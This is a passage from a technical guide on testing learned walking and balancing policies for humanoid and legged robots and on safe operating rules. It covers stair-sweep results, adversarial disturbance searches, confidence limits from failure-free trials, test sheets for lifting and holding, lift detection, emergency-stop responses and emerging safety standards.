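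Joint movements can also show where simulation differs from reality. *Booster Gym* (2025) plots joint angles and speeds during a walk at 0.5 metres per second in ten randomized simulations, in MuJoCo, and on the real robot. If the real robot's curve falls outside the range of the ten randomized simulations, the training ranges probably don't cover some property of that joint.

Testing in a second simulator can give misleading results. For Saturn Lite, the policy that did better in the second simulator later fell on the hardware. Switching simulators also changes the physics but not the scene, so it doesn't test how a policy behaves when the robot is hanging unless someone adds a rope to the simulation.

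### Sweep past the training ranges

A sweep varies one or two quantities in increments, ideally from well inside the training range to beyond it, with many runs at each value. *Mind Your Steps* (Montenegro, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for stairs. Its policy for the Booster T1 humanoid has no camera and receives a target position for each footstep. In simulation, the robot had to climb five steps, cross a platform and go down five steps. The table shows how often it succeeded in 100 runs for each combination of step length (stair depth) and height.

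| Step length | 8 cm high | 10 cm | 11 cm | 11.5 cm | 12 cm | 12.5 cm | 13 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 95% | 76% | 60% | 52% | 56% | 38% | 12% |
| 32.5 cm | 100% | 100% | 92% | 89% | 74% | 30% | 6% |
| 35 cm | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 89% | 47% | 19% |
| 37.5 cm | 100% | 100% | 99% | 86% | 88% | 87% | 46% |

The whole grid lies inside the training ranges of 20 to 40 centimetres for step length and up to 15 centimetres up or down for height. An audit would mark all 28 combinations as covered, but the robot failed more than half the time on 13-centimetre steps at every length.

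Montenegro and colleagues attribute many of the failures to tight clearance. On short steps the foot has to rise almost vertically, and a small error makes it hit the face of the next step, which caused 70 of the 88 falls on the shortest, highest steps. The training may have contributed in two ways. The simulated robot walked on movable pillars, and late in each step the target pillar slid to stay under the foot, so small errors did little harm. The program also drew each height independently. One rise in ten was at least 12 centimetres, so five in a row would occur once in 100,000 sequences.

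Small differences between neighbouring cells can be noise. Near 50 percent, 100 runs give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the increase from 52 to 56 percent in the top row is little evidence of a real difference.

Forces and loads can be swept in the same way. *ADAPT* (2026) trained a humanoid policy with outside forces of up to 40 newtons and tested it with up to 60. The policy walked better than the baseline at both levels. The choice of test values matters because two policies can perform about equally at one load and differ at a heavier one. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, the paper's policy got up in 76 percent of attempts with 10 kilograms of extra mass, and HoST got up in 78 percent. With 15 kilograms the rates were 60 and 36 percent, and with 20 kilograms they were 21 and 5 percent.

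*ROBOGATE* (2026) avoids testing every combination by using a two-stage search that concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. On these stairs, the same approach would use steps 11 to 13 centimetres high for most of the additional runs.

### Withhold a condition from training

A developer can also deliberately leave a kind of condition out of training and test the policy on it. The result gives some idea of how the policy will handle similar conditions that nobody listed. If the developer then adjusts the training until the policy passes, the condition is no longer a fair test.

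Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, trained a G1 on stairs, stepping stones, boxes and other terrains, using a height map of the ground. They withheld five others from training, including waves, pallets and 35-centimetre gaps. In simulation, the robot covered 84.6 percent of the commanded distance on the training terrains and 83.1 percent on the withheld ones. It fell in 3.3 percent of episodes on the training terrains and 5.2 percent on the withheld ones.

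The real G1 crossed a 55-centimetre gap and stepped off a 60-centimetre drop, both outside its training. It slowed down before the gap, although no reward term specifically encouraged this. Heyrman and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware course, so the result shows only that the policy can clear these obstacles, not how reliably it does so.

Dai and colleagues' G1 likewise crossed real stepping stones with irregular depths, an arrangement it had not trained on. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, and its terrain map came from a model built to match the course, so the trial tested walking more than perception. Montenegro and colleagues' policy had not trained on slopes, but it succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of runs on ramps that rose by up to 15 centimetres. The same policy failed on some stairs that were within its training ranges.

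#### Unseen terrain and unseen forces

These successes say little about being lifted or held. The robot's centre of mass $c$ moves according to

$$m\ddot{c} = m\mathbf{g} + \sum_i f_i + f_{\text{ext}}$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $\mathbf{g}$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $f_i$ is the force of the ground on foot $i$, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ is any other outside force. New terrain changes where the feet can land and how they can push, but it leaves $f_{\text{ext}}$ at zero. The policy can still keep its balance by choosing where to step and how hard to press. On a rope, every $f_i$ is zero, so stepping no longer helps. In a person's grip, $f_{\text{ext}}$ also changes as the robot moves.

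The policy's inputs also differ between the two cases. A wide gap appears in Heyrman and colleagues' height map as a larger version of something the policy met in training, but no input measures a rope. Their training included a temporary upward pull of up to half the robot's weight, like the one that helped Tiangong learn to get up, but they didn't reapply it in their tests.

The HAFO baseline's oscillation on a rope and the *ROOF* policy's trouble with a ladder point the same way.

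A force described as "unknown" may still be close to the training range. Dai and colleagues report that their policy withstood unknown pushes of up to 100 newton-metres for 0.2 seconds. If they mean newtons, the largest push would change a 35-kilogram G1's velocity by 0.57 metres per second, slightly more than the 0.5 used in training.

To test how a controller handles unseen forces, a developer has to withhold at least one force from training. For example, training could include pulls on the hands and ropes at the shoulders, while the test uses pulls on the waist. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. By the same reasoning, 1,000 runs with one withheld force provide only one example of an unseen force.

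### Search for failures automatically

Random tests rarely produce the worst sequence of disturbances. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network to find such sequences for the four-legged ANYmal. This attacker receives the same readings as the walking policy and loses reward for every time step the robot stays up. It also earns reward for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints, which guides its training before it has caused any falls.

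In the simpler of two examples, ANYmal walked on flat ground without cameras, and the attacker could push its torso with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with the same limit, including constant pushes and random pushes every two seconds, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The attacker made the robot fall every time. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple it with joysticks for five minutes each, three succeeded.

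The other policy had been used in an underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the real world. The attacker could give it misleading velocity commands, falsify its orientation by up to 3 degrees, or push its feet with up to 15 newtons along each axis. Attacks succeeded when they combined any two of these methods, but not when they used only one.

Shi and colleagues repeated an attack on the real robot using only commands and orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed upright with errors of up to 2 degrees, as in simulation. Peak errors of almost 3 degrees occurred during ordinary indoor walking, so the attack was realistic.

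Training against an attacker fixes only the weaknesses that the attacker can exploit. In one experiment, the attacker could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After the policy had learned to withstand these pushes, a new attacker toppled the robot by pushing the other way. Each search for weaknesses also tends to settle on one strategy, so developers need to run several searches with different rewards. Shi and colleagues did this and found self-collisions and overloaded knee motors as well as falls.

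*Keep on Going* (2025) applies the idea to humanoids. Its attacker looks for vulnerable moments in a G1's movements and tries to destabilize the robot with as little disturbance as possible. The policy then trains against this attacker.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that searches for unfamiliar states. The researchers wanted to predict when a G1's balancing policy could return the robot to a quiet stance within three seconds. They began with ordinary walking and with standing robots that suddenly moved at up to 3 metres per second. A program called the explorer then shifted the hip joints and pushed the torso with up to 50 newtons to find states in which the prediction was uncertain.

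They tested the prediction on states reached by applying 100 newtons to the pelvis, torso or feet for one second. The share of recoverable states it identified rose from 67 to 89 percent over 30 rounds of exploration, which took about six hours.

The explorer's available actions limit what it can find. In a test with a simple simulated car, the method confidently identified 66 percent of recoverable states when the explorer could only steer, and 92 percent when it could also move the car sideways. Similarly, an explorer that can only push a G1 horizontally won't reveal how the robot reacts to being lifted. For handling, the search should control the spring-and-damper model described earlier, including the height of its anchor.

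Developers can also build tests from known failures. *SafeFall* (2025) identified six factors behind falls on real hardware and combined one to three of them in each of 81,920 simulated runs. It used the runs to train a fall predictor, but the same method works for testing. Combining factors is useful because foot slippage during a control delay, for instance, may cause a fall that neither would cause alone.

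### What a run without failures proves

If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller has no failures in 300 trials, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 percent. *Physical AI* (2026) gives limits of 13.9 percent for 20 failure-free trials and 5.8 percent for 50. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent by the exact Clopper–Pearson method. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because common approximations are unreliable when failures are rare.

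A 1 percent limit on the failure rate may not be good enough, because a robot that starts from a frame 500 times a year could fail five times a year on average.

The trials also have to be independent. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every simulated episode. *Physical AI* warns that real trials often share a set-up or an operator. If someone performs 300 hanging starts in one afternoon with the same rope, all of them may succeed because that rope happens to be a suitable length.

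A limit on the failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions tested. Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials without a fall, which implies a failure rate below about 0.3 percent for those pushes. But the attacker made the same policy fail every time with pushes that were no stronger.

Let $p_k$ be the failure rate in condition $k$, $u_k$ the condition's share of real use, and $w_k$ its share of the test. The overall failure rates are

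$$P_{\text{use}} = \sum_k u_k\,p_k, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

If the test program never suspends the robot, $w_k$ for hanging is zero and $P_{\text{test}}$ does not include the failure rate while hanging. That rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, even after a million successful runs.

A test reveals little about a condition that appears in only a small share of its runs. If each of 300 runs has a 1 percent chance of including suspension, the test contains three such runs on average. Even if all three succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 63 percent. Each condition therefore needs its own batch of runs. Testing each of the 12 handling conditions listed earlier 300 times takes 3,600 runs, which fit into one round of 4,096 simulated robots.

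### Staged hardware trials

Hardware trials take time, and many projects run only a few. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) tested a policy five times with a 15-kilogram load and five times on oiled plastic, and the policy failed every time. After further training with about 30 minutes of real data per condition, it succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the load and 100 percent on oiled plastic. The original failures are good evidence of a gap, but five successes in five trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

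Larger trials are possible. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports sending a real ANYmal over a 25-centimetre step 100 times for each training method and each of three training runs.

Raising the difficulty gradually reduces the risk of damage and shows where the limit is. *PACE* (2026), a different method from Bjelonic and colleagues' PACE, increased a robot's load until the robot failed. With the baseline policy, the robot was stable carrying 7.5 kilograms and failed with 8, but it still walked with 11.5 when using the full method. Shi and colleagues stopped their real-world attacks before the robot hit the ground.

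*Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) reports a test that comes closer to handling. A fixed-length rope connected a real G1 robot's back to a hoist while the robot imitated five movements, and the test measured errors in joint position and speed. A handling test should also record the rope's tension and the load on the feet.

### A test sheet for holding, lifting and tethering

*ROBOGATE* notes that the ISO safety standards for industrial robots give limited guidance on checking learned policies, and that robotics has no established pass-or-fail check before release. Developers therefore have to write their own tests. The values below are starting points for testing a robot about the size of a G1 after it has passed the same tests in simulation.

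| Test | Set-up | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Padded strap from the forearm to a post, with a force gauge and a quick release | While the robot stands, pull with 10, 30, 60 and then 100 N for 1, 5 and 30 seconds, and release suddenly. |
| Lifting | Hoist attached to both shoulders, with a load cell in the rope and scales under the feet | Take 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent of the weight off the feet, wait 30 seconds at each level, and lower the robot again. |
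| Tethering | Elastic cord from the ankle to a floor anchor, with a force gauge and a quick release | Walk slowly until the cord is taut, command a stop after 3 seconds, then back up. Repeat with a stiffer cord and different amounts of slack. |

In the holding and tethering tests, a slack overhead rope should be ready to catch the robot. The frame has to withstand the robot's thrashing as well as its weight; DeREK's crane collapsed. Nobody should stand within reach of the limbs, so a strap replaces the person in the holding test. Lower torque limits make the early runs safer but change the robot's behaviour, so the final runs need the normal settings. An operator should stop the test if a joint stays at its torque limit for a second or the swinging grows.

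| Measurement | How to record it | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Motor readings, as a share of each motor's limit | Torque keeps rising although the joint can't move. |
| Joint speed | Joint sensors | Peaks grow from one swing to the next, or exceed those of normal walking. |
| Contact force | Force gauge or load cell | The robot pulls harder the longer something holds it. |
| Time to rest | Time from the start of the contact, and again from the release, until the torso and joints stay nearly still for a second | The robot doesn't settle, or takes longer at each repetition. |

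Feng and colleagues count a robot as stationary when its torso and joints move slowly enough and its torso is near its normal height. The speed limits also work for a suspended robot, but the height condition doesn't.

A useful comparison for the lifting test is the same robot hanging with its motors set only to resist movement. Friction and damping bring it to rest after a gentle nudge. If the robot takes much longer to stop swinging with the policy running, the policy is probably adding energy to the swing.

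Even if all twenty repetitions at one setting succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9 percent, so the tests can reveal frequent failures but can't rule out rare ones. A failure also doesn't prove a coverage gap, because excessive joint gains or a software fault can cause similar behavior. The developer can reproduce the test in simulation, add the missing force to the training, and retrain with everything else unchanged. If the real robot then settles under the new policy but still doesn't under the old one, the missing force was probably the cause.

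## Restrict operation to tested conditions

A robot often has to start work before its developers have fixed every gap that testing revealed. Until those gaps are fixed, operators have to keep the robot out of conditions that it failed in or was never tested in, and stop it safely if it encounters one anyway.

### Start-up and shutdown

In the G1's hanging start, described earlier, the operator lowers the robot to the floor before starting the motion program, so the balancing controller never runs in the air. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* also lists the states before the lowering. About a minute after power-on, the robot enters the zero-torque state, where the motors do nothing. The operator then switches it to damping, where the motors resist movement but don't cause any, and then to the ready state, where the robot takes a neutral posture.

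According to Liv, the team testing DeREK started the policy before the robot's feet were on the ground. The startup sequence relies on the operator to judge when they are on the ground. A developer can add an interlock that prevents the policy from starting until the feet have carried, say, 80 percent of the robot's weight for a second. For the 35-kilogram G1, that is about 275 newtons. A policy trained for suspended starts, like that of Dong and colleagues, needs this protection less.

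A rope can pull on the robot while the policy is running during shutdown, even if it doesn't during start-up. In MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, the operator reattaches the rope to the standing robot, raises the hook until the rope is taut, and only then switches to damping. The controller is therefore still running when the rope begins to pull. In standing mode, the H1 starts stepping if a disturbance upsets its balance, so raising the hook too far could make it step while the rope carries part of its weight. The lifting test described earlier should include tightening the rope before the switch to damping.

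The G1 can also start without a frame. It can stand up from a chair, but someone has to hold its shoulders. It can also get up from its back on its own while everyone keeps their distance, but MYBOTSHOP restricts this second method to flat, hard ground and advises against it for robots with dexterous hands.

The riskiest shutdown is while the robot is standing freely, which MYBOTSHOP marks "Danger". One person puts one hand between the robot's legs and the other on the bracket behind its shoulders. When the robot switches to damping, it loses its balance and the person has to lower it to the floor. MYBOTSHOP recommends shutting the robot down while it is sitting or hanging.

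The damping command is also the emergency stop, and its buttons can differ. MYBOTSHOP lists L2 and B for the G1, while ManualsLib's copy of Unitree's manual lists L1 and A. An operator who learned one combination may press the wrong buttons on another robot. Start-up includes the damping command, so at every hanging start the operator can check that the stop works before taking the robot off the rope.

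### Who may touch a running robot

Boston Dynamics tells owners to power Spot off before lifting it because the robot may "flail its legs in an attempt to control its balance". Dong and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for their oscillating baseline. Boston Dynamics' older *SPOT User Manual* forbids handling the robot unless the motor lockout is engaged, a button that mechanically disconnects motor power. A mechanical lockout is safer than a software mode because no policy can override it.

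Other companies' rules are broader. UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, forbids moving its robot while it is powered on or before the battery has entered sleep mode. It also requires a dedicated lifting device and forbids one person from moving or dragging the robot by hand. InDro Robotics, a distributor of Unitree's four-legged B1, tells users in its *Declaration Warning* not to touch the robot once it is on.

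A complete ban wouldn't work for the G1, since its seated start requires someone to hold it with the power on. Rules that depend on the robot's state are more practical. A site could begin with these:

| State of the robot | Who may touch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power off or motors locked out | Trained handlers | Loose joints can still pinch fingers. |
| Zero torque or damping, supported by a frame | The operator | The motors don't start any movement. |
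| Standing up from a chair | One assigned person, at the shoulders or handle | The robot needs support. |
| Standing or walking | Nobody, unless the robot has passed the holding test | It may step or swing an arm in response. |
| Getting up from the floor | Nobody | Its limbs make large, forceful movements. |

Rules to protect bystanders usually set a minimum distance. InDro Robotics' *Safety Instructions* for a legged robot and NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety*, a university's rules for its robot dog, both require at least 2 metres from crowds and obstacles. That is little room for a large humanoid. A 1.8-metre H1 could fall across most of that distance, and a G1 at its top speed of 2 metres per second covers it in one second.

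Manufacturers also exclude some places and uses. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state that Spot is not intended for use in homes or near children. Unitree tells Go1 owners not to push or kick the robot suddenly, and its warranty doesn't cover the resulting damage. Brief pushes are the only external disturbance in Unitree's published training defaults, so a condition used in training may still fall outside the permitted use.

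Written rules have little effect on bystanders who haven't read them. The American company Agility Robotics instead used fences to separate employees from every Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories, that it had deployed by the time of its *Built for the Real World*. Such barriers take up a lot of space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

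### Detecting an unfamiliar condition

If someone breaks the rules and lifts a running robot, the robot needs to detect it. Both feet are off the ground when the robot is lifted, but also for part of each running stride. An accelerometer can tell the two apart because it reads close to zero in free flight and 9.8 metres per second squared when something holds the robot still.

This follows from the equation for the robot's centre of mass given earlier. If $a$ is the accelerometer reading (acceleration minus gravity), $m$ is the robot's mass and $f_i$ is the force on foot $i$, the outside force is

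$$f_{\text{ext}} = m\,a - \sum_i f_i$$

The foot forces can come from sensors in the feet or from an estimate based on the joint torques. The formula also assumes that the accelerometer moves with the centre of mass, which is only roughly true when the limbs move fast. For the G1, the vertical forces would be:

| Situation | $m\,a$ | Load on the feet | Remaining force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 343 N | 343 N | 0 N |
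| Both feet off the ground while running | 0 N | 0 N | 0 N |
| Half the weight on a rope | 343 N | 172 N | 172 N |
| Hanging from a rope | 343 N | 0 N | 343 N |
| Lying on its back | 343 N | About 0 N | About 343 N |

Torso tilt distinguishes a robot lying down from one hanging upright. A robot sitting on a chair is harder to distinguish from one hanging from a rope, so the program also has to check whether the robot is supposed to be sitting.

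A 10 percent error in the estimated foot load produces a false outside force of 34 newtons. The formula can still detect lifting despite this error, but it can miss a light grip. It also misses opposing pulls because they cancel out.

Joint torque can reveal some grips that the formula misses. If a joint pushes hard for a second without moving, something is probably blocking it. But normal walking also produces sudden torques, and the torque-based detector missed most of the entanglement in the Southampton forest.

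A tilt limit is simple but gives little warning. Suppose a robot with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor begins to topple from a 10-degree lean. It takes about half a second to reach a 30-degree limit, and only another 0.3 seconds to hit the floor. A tilt limit also does not detect when a robot is hanging upright.

#### Learned monitors

A neural network can replace fixed limits by learning which readings usually precede a failure or which ones are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues' recoverability monitor for the G1, described in the section on testing, is a recent example. It correctly classified 89 percent of recoverable states, so a robot that stopped whenever the monitor did not classify a state as recoverable would stop unnecessarily in 11 percent of them.

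That 11 percent applies to strongly disturbed robots, so false alarms during ordinary walking may be much rarer. A missed fall, where the monitor predicts a recovery but the robot falls, is more dangerous than a false alarm.

A monitor that checks often can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is tiny. At 50 checks a second, it makes 1.44 million checks in an eight-hour shift, so to average one false alarm per shift, it can be wrong only once in all those checks. Requiring a warning to last half a second before the robot responds removes many brief errors, but delays the response by that long.

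Most alarms will be false if real events are rare. Suppose people lift a running robot twice a day, and the monitor detects both events but also raises ten false alarms. Then only one alarm in six is real. The false alarms are a nuisance if they make the robot pause its task, but if they cut the power, they make the robot fall ten times a day.

Robot lawnmowers commonly stop their blades when someone lifts them. Boston Dynamics (for Spot) and Unitree (for the Go1) instead put the responsibility on the person lifting the robot, which suggests that neither company relied on automatic lift detection for those robots.

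### Choosing a stop response

Industrial machines usually become safe when they lose power, but a balancing robot falls. If someone is holding it, they suddenly have to support up to its full weight.

Agility found that a safety system can itself cause falls. It had connected an early Digit to an external safety controller, and the robot fell when communication between them failed. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes.

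A category 1 stop needs a working balance controller. If the robot is hanging from a rope, the controller may be making it thrash, and the robot may never come to rest while the controller is running. The stop therefore needs a time limit, after which the robot switches to damping.

#### Damping and stiff joints

Damping removes the spring term from the PD formula and leaves $\tau = -k_d\,\dot{q}$. A joint under a steady load $\tau_{\text{load}}$ then turns at a speed of about

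$$\dot{q} = \frac{\tau_{\text{load}}}{k_d}$$

If each knee of a G1 carries half the robot's weight, acting 10 centimetres from the joint, the load is about 17 newton-metres. With the walking policy's knee damping gain of 4, given in the first section, the knee would turn at 4.3 radians per second and fold 90 degrees in under 0.4 seconds. With a gain of 40, it would take nearly four seconds. MYBOTSHOP describes the G1 as falling "slowly" in damping mode, so that mode presumably uses much more damping than the walking policy.

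More damping makes the legs fold more slowly but doesn't keep the robot from tipping over. It works best when a rope or chair already supports the robot, as in the recommended shutdown procedures.

UBTECH's remote control has a key that stiffens the robot's joints, and a button on the robot's back cuts the power if that doesn't work. Stiff joints stop the arms from flailing, but they can also trap a hand. A robot that is already balanced may stay up when its joints stiffen, but one in mid-step topples. If it is as tall as the G1 and falls like a uniform rod, its head hits the floor at about 6 metres per second.

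#### Digit 5 and kneeling

Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is designed to avoid contact altogether. When its sensors detect a person nearby, it moves away, stops or lowers itself to a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so for now the public evidence is mainly Agility's own description and video.

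Kneeling lowers the centre of mass and leaves the robot less far to fall if it then loses power. But it takes time, during which the robot still has to balance, possibly with a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms). If a person approaches at speed $v$, detection takes $t_1$, kneeling takes $t_2$, and the robot could fall across a distance $r$, it has to notice the person from at least

$$S = v\,(t_1 + t_2) + r$$

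If a person walks briskly at 1.6 metres per second, detection takes 0.2 seconds, kneeling takes 1.5 seconds and the robot is 1.8 metres tall, $S$ is about 4.5 metres. The two times are guesses, but a person who comes round a corner may well be closer than 4.5 metres.

Agility's goal is "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people at a safe distance without barriers. That definition doesn't cover a person who is already holding the robot. If the robot kneels while someone is holding it, it pulls the person down and its knees fold close to their hands. Kneeling also needs a clear, fairly flat floor, so it is a poor response on stairs.

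#### Recovery policies

A separate recovery policy shouldn't start while someone is within the robot's reach, because of the injury risk described earlier for Tiangong. A recovery policy trained only on the ground may also thrash as badly as the walking policy when the robot is in the air.

#### Matching the response to the support

The table compares the options. Its entries follow from the mechanics above, and a developer should check them with the test sheet.

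| Response | Robot standing freely | Robot held by a person | Robot hanging from a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Collapses | Drops its weight onto the person | Goes limp, and the rope holds it |
| Damping | Sinks or topples | The person has to take the weight | Settles |
| Stiff joints | Stays up if already balanced | Stops flailing, but may trap a hand | Stops flailing, but may keep swinging |
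| Controlled stop on its feet | Usually stays up | Works only if the policy can balance while held | May never come to rest |
| Kneel or sit | Ends low and stable | Pulls the person down | Moves its legs without reaching the floor |
| Recovery policy | Useful only after a fall | May hit the person | May thrash |

Damping is the best response when the robot is hanging, and a controlled stop is best when it is standing freely. A robot that people are holding should keep its balance until they have attached a rope or moved it to a chair, and only then switch to damping. This requires a policy that has passed the holding test. Without one, every option for a held robot is risky, so keeping people away matters more.

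The stop control also has to be within reach, and the person pressing it should know whether the robot will stay standing. Boran argues for a button that staff can hit without thinking, after an employee in Cupertino tried to stop the X2 from a phone. Agility supplied a control pendant with earlier Digits. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the company has now teamed up with FORT Robotics, whose pendant lets a person stop a Digit 5 instantly.

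### Safety standards for balancing robots

The main international project is ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In its proposal for the standard, ISO explained that existing standards didn't fully cover these robots. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

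The standard was still a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still needed further review and voting before publication. European adoption began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. A second part will cover how companies integrate such robots into their workplaces.

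ISO's public summary doesn't mention any tests for lifting, holding or restraint. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include a bystander grabbing the robot. Manufacturers would find it hard to call lifting unforeseeable when their own manuals warn against it. The detailed requirements will determine whether they have to test for it.

The standard won't cover many of the incidents described earlier. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a restaurant or a festival. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, which could rule out a humanoid that someone drives with a joystick.

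Agility is also contributing to R15.108, an American technical report on industrial robots that balance, and to ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the use of AI in safety functions. For TS 22440, it argues that companies should monitor deployed systems for conditions they didn't anticipate during development. This would help find coverage gaps.

China is developing its own standards. Its market regulator approved six for humanoids in October 2026, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). That one is a "GB/T" standard, so it is recommended rather than mandatory. A government draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

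*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research has been slow to adopt the main safety standards. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standardization. For now, buyers who need to know how a robot behaves when people lift or restrain it have to ask the manufacturer for test results or test the robot themselves.
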